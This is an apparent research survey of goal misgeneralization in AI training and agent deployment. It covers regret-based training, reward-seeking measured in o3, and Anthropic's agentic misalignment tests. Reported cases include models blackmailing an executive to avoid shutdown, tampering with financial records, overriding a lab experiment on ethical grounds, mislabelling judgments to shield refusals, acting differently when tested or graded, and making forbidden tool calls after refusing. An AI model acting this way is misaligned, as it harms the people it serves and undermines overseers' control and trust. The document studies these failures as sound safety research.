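*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also tests these ideas in three families of computer-generated mazes. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, also trained with shares of 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained policies only on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table shows roughly how large the share had to be for ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, to produce the intended behaviour.

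| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The proportion of distinguishing levels can be too small even when a developer might consider it generous.

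The researchers compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random edits to levels and keeps the edited versions if their estimated regret is high. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score in each level. For this, the researchers used either the highest score the agent had reached there or an exact figure from a program that solved the maze.

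In the corner maze, every regret-based method produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The editing method with exact scores succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, including 1 in 100,000. This is strong evidence that searching for high regret can work, but exact scores require a program that solves each level exactly, which is rarely available outside small test worlds.

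A regret-based method that only stores levels cannot train on a distinguishing level until one turns up by chance, so it failed when these levels were too rare. In the main experiments, a regret-based method that also edits levels failed when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, because its edits could not turn an ordinary level into one. In a separate test with edits that could do this, the method worked even when the original mix contained none.

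The other failure came from poor estimates of regret. Most levels in the key maze had 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent seldom scored high in these by chance, so the highest recorded score was well below what was possible, and the estimated regret was small. The editing method then concentrated on the wrong levels and did worse than ordinary training.

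The approach also assumes that developers can train on levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, once a search has found them. Developers do not need to know the proxy goal in advance, but their simulator must be able to produce a level that exposes it. For a driverless taxi's confirmation requests, the case that exposes it is a blackout in which many cars ask for help at once. A simulator that models one car at a time cannot produce that case.

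The second assumption is that the reward function is right in those levels. In Alice's example, the written reward gives the direct route across lava a score of −6 and the detour −10, so a robot that takes the detour has a regret of 4 under that reward. An adversary would select maps like this one and train the robot to cross the lava. Searching harder for rare cases makes an error in the reward more harmful, because a designer is least likely to have checked the reward in those cases.

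### Mixtures of conditional policies

A language model may be able to behave in several quite different ways before reinforcement learning starts, and training may then mainly change which of them it uses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

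Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each πᵢ is a complete policy that may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. In their simplified model, the policies stay fixed and training changes only the weights. Each weight depends on an underlying score, and if rᵢ is the average training reward of policy i and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, that score changes at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

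Policies with above-average reward gain weight, and in the long run only those with the highest reward remain. The formula does not depend on how a policy behaves outside the training prompts.

Ties in training reward are more worrying. Suppose two policies with initial weights of 0.6 and 0.2 both earn 1 in training, while a third, with the remaining 0.2, earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the first policy's score rises at a rate of 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12 and the second's at 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio between the weights of two such policies keeps growing. If the first policy pursues a proxy goal and the second the intended one, training strengthens the initial bias towards the proxy without any evidence in its favour.

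To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labeled A and refuses if they are labeled B. Bob does the reverse. After training on 1,500 example answers, the model responded as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning only on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers.

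| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Label A | 40% | 63% |
| Label B | 40% | 0% |

The model now answered as Alice almost every time, so it refused everything with label B. These refusals do not reflect a lack of knowledge, because the questions were the same under both labels and the original Gemma model answered about 65% of them correctly. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern with three other language models and with two different sets of questions in place of the labels. It also appeared when the two policies reasoned in different languages, English or Chinese, instead of having different names.

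They then built more elaborate mixtures. With six kinds of task, they could train a model on any three and it would refuse the other three. Another model used years as labels. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its results for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on tasks from 2026 did not improve its results for 2027. Regular retraining on recent tasks would not fix this, because the model would always be one year behind.

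The researchers deliberately put these policies into the models, so the experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how often they arise naturally. Real settings seldom carry explicit labels, but a model may still tell them apart by their format or purpose. This could be one reason why safety training in conversation has not always carried over to tool use.

### More varied training

The usual remedy for a proxy goal is to train on more varied settings, and some evidence supports it. Longer episodes fixed the problem in the shield-collecting agent, and moving a few coins fixed it in the CoinRun agents. In both cases, the added variety included situations where the proxy goal and the intended goal required different behavior, and the reward in those situations was correct. Other kinds of variety may help little. CoinRun's changing obstacles did not help, and the models built by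 Barzdukas and colleagues could train on three kinds of task and still refuse the other three.

Training in varied environments can also favour an unwanted strategy if that strategy works in all of them. Suppose a developer does 1,000 training runs in one environment. A trick that works only there can earn reward in every run, and so can a general strategy such as working out what the scoring process checks. If the developer instead spreads the runs evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward in only 10 runs, while the general strategy can still earn it in all 1,000.

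*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start. The less likely it is at first, the more diversity this takes, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers compare and test such arguments with measurements, because discussion so far has been mostly qualitative.

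A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 60%. The covariance between such reasoning and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.7, so one round of selection raises the share of answers involving such reasoning from 50% to about 57%. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched the changes they measured in language models during reinforcement learning.

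The idea that variety can favour reward-seeking is compatible with the maze results. In the maze, going to the corner fails once the cheese moves, and only the intended strategy works everywhere. Language-model training has at least two general strategies, doing what the user or developer wants and doing what the grader rewards. When the grader is accurate, both lead to the same behaviour, so every such environment is non-distinguishing. When the grader is wrong, they lead to different behaviour, but the reward favours the reward-seeker. Minimax regret training cannot correct this, because a policy that always maximises the grader's score has zero regret by that score in every level.

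### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour for the same reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. They define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on such beliefs, so a model that cheats by skipping difficult tests out of habit may not count as reward-seeking.

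They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

gap = rate of the first style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe two parties in conflict because models trained on documents about only one party tended to assume that others wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues put the claims in training documents because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise that it was being tested. As a check, they trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks,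 each model's gaps showed that it favoured the party it had learned to please.

The main experiment used several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied from test to test.

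Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

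| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The absolute rates are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent to the model. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

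These results are evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but they do not isolate the effect of variety, because the late version of o3 had received more training than the early one. A direct test would keep the amount of computing fixed, vary the number of environments and measure the gap each time.

The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Olmo's training differed from o3's in many ways, so this does not refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that such training always produces a reward-seeker.

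An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on whether a grader is present. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude in the environments that most encouraged cheating. It cheated on benchmarks, but did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused, which tests without a visible grader would have missed.

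## Language models trained in conversation and used as agents

A chatbot asked for something harmful can at worst write a harmful answer, which a person must still read and act on. A language-model agent can also write a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and the details to pass to it. A program then carries out the call, which may send an email, change a student's grade or move money before anyone has read the call. Moving from chat to agent work therefore changes both the available actions and the transition law, even if nobody retrains the model.

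In chat, avoiding harmful text and avoiding harm require the same behaviour, so chat training cannot distinguish between the two goals. A model may learn to avoid harmful text as a proxy goal, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right, and later make a harmful tool call that it would have refused to describe. Standard safety tests are unlikely to reveal this. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which evaluate what a model writes.

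### Blackmail tests and three explanations

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment. Each test gives a model a goal, some tools and a fictional workplace in which an unethical act would serve the goal. In the best-known test, the model reads emails showing that the company is about to shut it down and that a person involved in the decision is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

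Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same research, looked for the cause. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its safety data consisted of ordinary chat without any tools. That had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat. The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding such behaviour.
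2. The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

Kutasov and colleagues think the third explanation is largely responsible. They suggest that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it like the many science fiction stories in which an AI behaves badly.

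In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training seems to have shaped a character called Claude more than the model's expectations of AIs in general. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

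The researchers also tried to change those expectations directly. They trained a newly pretrained model on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of stories about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. The stories were not aimed at blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The resulting model was significantly less misaligned than one trained without the stories. The third explanation predicts this result, but such stories might reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

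To test the other two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small model with reinforcement learning. If the rewards encouraged blackmail, misalignment should have risen during training, but it fell even in the version that had received no special preparation. However, they used only environments that target harmlessness, so training on coding or other work could still have contributed. The result is therefore better evidence against the first explanation than against the second.

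### Demonstrating behaviour and teaching reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct these failures by training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to the tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. After training on these transcripts, the model's average misalignment rate on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

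The researchers then changed how they generated the responses. They gave the model extra instructions about honesty, openness, respect for rules and similar things, and deleted these instructions before training. The model declined the unethical option in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to discuss why the option was wrong. This discussion was part of the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

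A third set of examples looked nothing like the tests. In these conversations, the model has no tools, and a user who faces the dilemma asks it for advice. In one, a security engineer at an electricity company wants to let automated defences do more without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can. The model declines to pick a threshold, but it asks what caused an earlier accident with automated defences and suggests that the system act alone only when the action is minor and easy to reverse.

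| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Approximate misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, right behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| Near-copies with reasons, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a set of near-copies 28 times larger. This supports the view that Claude 4's safety training had a gap, since a small amount of the right data filled it. But the advice data contained no tools and still transferred better than examples of an agent at work, which counts against a simple version of this diagnosis, that chat data fail to transfer because they lack tools.

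In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the 22% of the model with no extra training. The rewriting didn't change the format, which suggests that almost all of the benefit came from the content of the answers.

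The subject of the conversations may also matter. In most of Anthropic's earlier harmlessness environments, a user asks for something harmful and the model has to recognise that the request is harmful. A model can learn to do that without considering the consequences of its own actions. The advice conversations are about people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, which is also the agent's position in the blackmail test.

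These results don't fully isolate the effect of reasons. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can improve it in many ways besides giving a better explanation. The comparison between the two sets of near-copies is cleaner because the model declined the unethical option in both, but the extra instructions may also have made its answers more cautious or deferential.

The format of the training data also had some effect. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to their chat environments for reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. The model's results on the misalignment tests then improved slightly but significantly faster. Because the researchers made both changes at once, it is unclear which one helped.

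They also tried teaching the constitution through documents that discuss it, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. A large set of these documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the advantage from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and so did Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the name test's result that a model can know how Claude should behave without fully applying it to itself.

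### Test scores and behaviour elsewhere

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on near-copies. The experimental versions of Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern. Training on near-copies did little to improve scores on a broader automated assessment, and the version trained on ethical advice scored best. Kutasov and colleagues consider training so close to a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

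Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment tests when Anthropic reviewed them in May 2026. The earliest of these scores are weak evidence of how the models would behave in a real workplace. Anthropic withheld the full results from the Haiku 4.5 system card, the safety report published with the model (quoted in Willison, 2025), because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative.

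Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure how much such awareness affects behaviour. Researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with recognising a test, and misaligned behaviour increased in some scenarios. Even then, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Awareness of being tested therefore explains only part of the improvement over those models.

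Anthropic has since changed its practice. In a risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it says that it did not train the model on near-copies of any alignment test, and that its remedy for blackmail took several months to develop and used data very different from the test. These later models' scores are therefore better evidence than Sonnet 4.5's, but the tests still cover only a few kinds of scenario.

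*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in new simulated workplace scenarios, each run 20 times per model. In one, a company founder asks an agent to change financial records in a way that hides a suspicious payment to himself. Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 runs, Opus 4.8 in 1, Sonnet 4.6 in none and DeepSeek V4 in all 20.

In another scenario, an AI laboratory was going ahead with an experiment over the agent's ethical objections. Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in 5, although both told the team what they had done. These runs cannot show whether training a model to reason about ethics makes it more willing to overrule people on ethical grounds, because Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, from other developers, also intervened, in 10 and 7 runs respectively. Lynch and colleagues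 warn against ranking models by these figures, since they developed the scenarios by searching for failures in particular models.

Claude models also proved unreliable as judges of other models. Lynch and colleagues asked them whether another model had obeyed an instruction that it had refused on ethical grounds. When the prompt stated that an accurate label would help train future models out of such refusals, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62–86% of calls. For Opus 4.8, reversing the stated consequence cut the rate from 74% to 3%. The judge's only action was to write a label, and the label's stated effect on later training seems to have influenced its choice.

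Anthropic has published an assessment of the most serious failures, four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions explicitly described a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because a configuration error had left the internet open. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, kept reasoning as if everything were simulated despite considerable evidence that it was not.

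Tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model showed little misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment, about as little as Opus 4.8. The company had never tested an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted scope. In a simulation of the incident that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated before doing so that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

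### Refusals and forbidden calls in the same run

In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira gave harmful requests to six frontier models in simulated workplaces, in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The models could call tools, which returned invented data. One program checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions, and another checked whether the model's final message contained a refusal. A run counted as a gap if the model refused in its final message but had also attempted a forbidden call.

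The table gives the results under ordinary instructions and under instructions that told the model to check whether each action was authorised and appropriate.

| Model | Any forbidden call, ordinary | Any forbidden call, safety | Refusal and forbidden call, ordinary | Refusal and forbidden call, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
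| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% |

In most runs with a forbidden call, the model simply went along with the request and gave no clean refusal. Under ordinary instructions, Grok attempted a forbidden call in 67% of runs but also refused in only 4%. Refusing in text while still attempting the call was less common overall, though it made up a substantial share of GPT-5.2's failures.

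The gap looks larger as a share of refusals, which is the measure that matters to someone who treats a refusal as a sign of safety. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. The share was 7% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. Safety instructions lowered the range to between 1% and 31%.

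Some of these cases are less contradictory than they seem. The tool calls come before the final message, so a model may look up confidential records, notice what they contain and then decline to pass them on. The scoring counts this as a gap. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that the lookup is already a violation, because a real system would have handed over the data by then. Their argument is reasonable where access itself is restricted, but looking up records and then withholding them is a different failure from refusing to do something and doing it anyway.

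One transcript shows an agent relying on an unverified assumption about its setting. Claude recognised that a request was an attempt at manipulation and decided not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. A separate program blocked the calls in that run, but they would have gone through in the runs that had no such program.

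Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data for all six models. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted such calls, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 10 percentage points.

### Conditioned divergence

*Mind the GAP* did not pair each request with a version without tools, so it cannot show how often a model would refuse a request in chat and then carry it out as an agent. Gupta, Saha and colleagues made that comparison with five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026). They wrote each harmful request in three versions: one for plain chat, one for a model with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. A program checked each tool call against 20 rules about unsafe actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required authorisation.

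Their main measure, conditioned divergence, counts only the requests that the model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

A model that rarely refuses requests in chat will make many unsafe calls when used as an agent, including on requests it did not refuse in chat. Excluding the calls on those requests distinguishes refusals that fail to carry over from refusals that were rare to begin with.

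Qwen3-14B received 384 harmful requests and refused about 289 of them in chat. When it had tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 52%. It made unsafe calls on about 209 of the 384 requests overall, so about 59 of these were among the 95 or so requests it had not refused in chat, a rate of 62%. The model was therefore only about 10 percentage points less likely to make an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat than on those it had not.

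The table gives the same figures for all five models. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, refused in chat (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe call, not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
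| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Refusals carried over to some extent. Every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat, and for Llama the rate was about half as high. But Qwen's conditioned divergence was more than twice Llama's, a difference that could not have been predicted from the chat results, where the two models refused almost the same share of requests.

A model may also have a low figure only because it seldom uses tools. Command R has the lowest conditioned divergence, but it called a tool on just 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. *Mind the GAP* has the same problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool call in 74% of runs under ordinary instructions. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11–24% of them.

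Added pressure raised conditioned divergence to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, but did not raise it for the other three models. Safety reminders in the background instructions lowered it for all five, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. A reminder is therefore worth including, but a developer would have to measure its effect on each model.

### Wording, tools and the refusal signal

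In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the tool versions of a request ask the model to use particular tools, while the chat version doesn't mention tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the new wording. Rewording a chat request would probably also change some refusals, and conditioned divergence counts all such changes as failures to transfer. A cleaner experiment would vary the wording and the availability of tools separately.

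*Mind the GAP* offers some indirect evidence on wording. Half of its requests named the tools to use, and half described only the goal. This difference in wording significantly affected forbidden calls in only one of the six models, GPT-5.2. Naming a tool is therefore unlikely to explain the whole problem, at least in those models, but this comparison also lacks a version without tools.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause in the internal activity of their five models. Earlier research had found that chat models represent refusal partly as a single direction in this activity, so a stronger signal along that direction usually accompanies a refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the request came with tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86.

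Restoring the signal to its strength in chat prevented only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four of the models, so the weaker signal does not seem to be the whole cause. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made few to begin with. In most of the successful cases, the model stopped calling tools altogether instead of making a safer call. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts, which limits its usefulness in agents that are meant to act.

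The five models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024, and none comes from a developer known to have used anything like Anthropic's ethical advice training. Their results show that the gap can be large, but don't reliably indicate how large it is in current frontier models.

The models in *Mind the GAP* were more capable, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had been trained on agent scenarios with opportunities for misconduct. When the instructions encouraged tool use, it had by far the lowest share of refusals accompanied by forbidden calls. The training may not be the reason, because Sonnet 4.5 also used tools far less than the others under ordinary instructions, and was about as likely as they were to make a forbidden call once it used any tools.

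## Lessons that agents store and reuse

An agent that keeps notes on its past work can learn new habits without retraining. Everything it learns this way is text that a person can read, so assumptions should be easier to find in a stored lesson than in a trained policy, at least if the lesson records where it applies.

### From a finished run to a lesson

DAEDALUS, described earlier, rewrites its advice between attempts at the same task. Other memory systems apply what they learn to new tasks. In these systems, a language model reads the record of a finished run, labelled only as a success or a failure, and writes a short lesson or a workflow (a reusable sequence of steps). When a new task arrives, the system adds either all the stored items or only those from the most similar tasks to the agent's prompt.

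*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems that store lessons for agents to reuse. ExpeL keeps a list of general rules and edits it after reading each successful run. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successful runs into procedures. ReasoningBank learns from failures as well as successes, and retrieves strategies from tasks that resemble the new one.

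Assumptions enter mainly when a model writes a lesson from a past run. In one of Lee and colleagues' training runs, an agent took 20 actions to put a kettle on a shelf. The label shows that the run succeeded, but not which actions mattered or whether they would work in another kitchen, so the model writing the lesson has to guess.

A lesson that an agent correctly draws from its record can still be wrong in a later setting. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which a control reverses direction between levels 4 and 5, and again before level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5. It could not have detected the mistake from the level 4 record, because the direction was correct in that level. In two runs, the agent then rewrote its script to take the direction as an input, and in level 6 it found the right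 value within a few actions. In the third, it corrected the stored value for level 5, carried that value into level 6 and failed again.

The policy-reuse algorithms described earlier score each old policy by its results in the new setting, but agents often rely on a stored lesson without first testing it there.

### Failures traced to stored lessons

Lee and colleagues looked for tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. They found 355 such failures across five memory systems, in simulated housework, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, customer service and everyday apps. A second language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and judged the cause. It attributed 184 of the failures (52%) to the agent following an item stored in memory.

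| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 | A false rule about when a lamp task is finished |
| The agent applied a sound item outside its scope | 41 | After placing an order for a friend, the agent sent an unrequested text because a lesson covered contacts who expect a reply |
| The agent misused a sound item | 45 | From a rule that an order's items can change only once, the agent concluded that its address could change several times |
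| The agent overlooked a better item | 28 | The agent followed a rule for looking up contacts but ignored one about reading every page of results, and missed one of six friends |
| No link to memory | 171 | The agent topped up a payment account without being asked, which no lesson suggested |

In the lamp example, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. According to a rule from ExpeL, such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, "either on the surface or in your hand". The agent turned on the lamp next to the vase and stopped, but the task required it to hold the vase. One of the runs the rule was drawn from contradicts it, because the lamp was already on with a pencil beside it and the task still continued for several more turns until the agent picked up the pencil. The agent with the vase had only the rule, so it couldn't compare the rule with that run.

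Incorrect stored items caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of AWM's 68. Both systems learned only from successful runs in this study, so ExpeL's false rules cannot have come from misreading failed runs. AWM's workflows may be wrong less often because they describe steps that worked somewhere, whereas a general rule makes a broader claim. More of AWM's failures, 24 in all, happened because the agent misused a workflow or applied it to the wrong task.

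A stored workflow can make an agent perform much worse when the agent applies it to the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) describes a science simulation in which an agent retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed the steps exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. An agent without memory solved the same task.

Coding agents can misapply lessons stored in memory. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested five memory systems on 76 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without memory. Manual inspection of the failures found 115 cases in which memory visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. In other cases, it adopted a lesson whose assumptions did not fit the task, or kept following a lesson despite conflicting evidence.

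These counts depend on the reasons an agent gave in writing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that those reasons may differ from what caused the failure.

### Gain, regression and chance

An average score can hide failures of this kind, because memory may solve some new tasks while breaking others. Lee and colleagues therefore report two rates:

Gain = P(success with memory | failure without memory)

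Regression = P(failure with memory | success without memory)

A task counts as a success without memory if the agent solved it in at least two of three attempts.

The researchers' own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the run that produced it and to the full record of that run. The prompt instructs the agent to open these when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, or when an action fails. For comparison, a "lessons only" version provides the same lessons without the links or the instruction to follow them.

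| System | Average score | Regression | Gain above a rerun (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% on a rerun | 0 |
| ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank | 80.3–81.7 | Similar to a rerun, or higher | 7–14 |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% | 27 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% | 35 |

Running the agent again without memory produced a "regression" of 9.7%. Language-model agents act differently from run to run, so they sometimes fail tasks they usually solve. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It will fail about 10 of them on a rerun. If memory prevents 7 of those failures but causes 2 others, regression will be 5%, well below the rate for the rerun, even though memory did some harm.

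Lee and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that individual lessons can cause failures, but not that memory makes agents less reliable overall. Both versions of their system failed fewer previously solved tasks than a rerun did, although only WikiTrace's confidence interval lay entirely below the rerun's. For the older systems, most of the measured regression could be chance. Chance probably also explains many of the 171 failures with no link to memory, since an agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three attempts in a row.

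Access to the source runs seems to help, but not only because agents read them. When an agent opened a past run, it changed its plan in 43% of cases. WikiTrace also outscored the lessons-only version in runs where the agent opened nothing. The agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so the instruction to check may have made it more selective.

*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups past runs by their underlying workflow and writes a general skill for each group. Across several kinds of task, these skills raised three models' average scores from 29 to 44, from 41 to 48 and from 34 to 47. But scores fell in some categories. The second model's score on web browsing dropped from 48 to 34.

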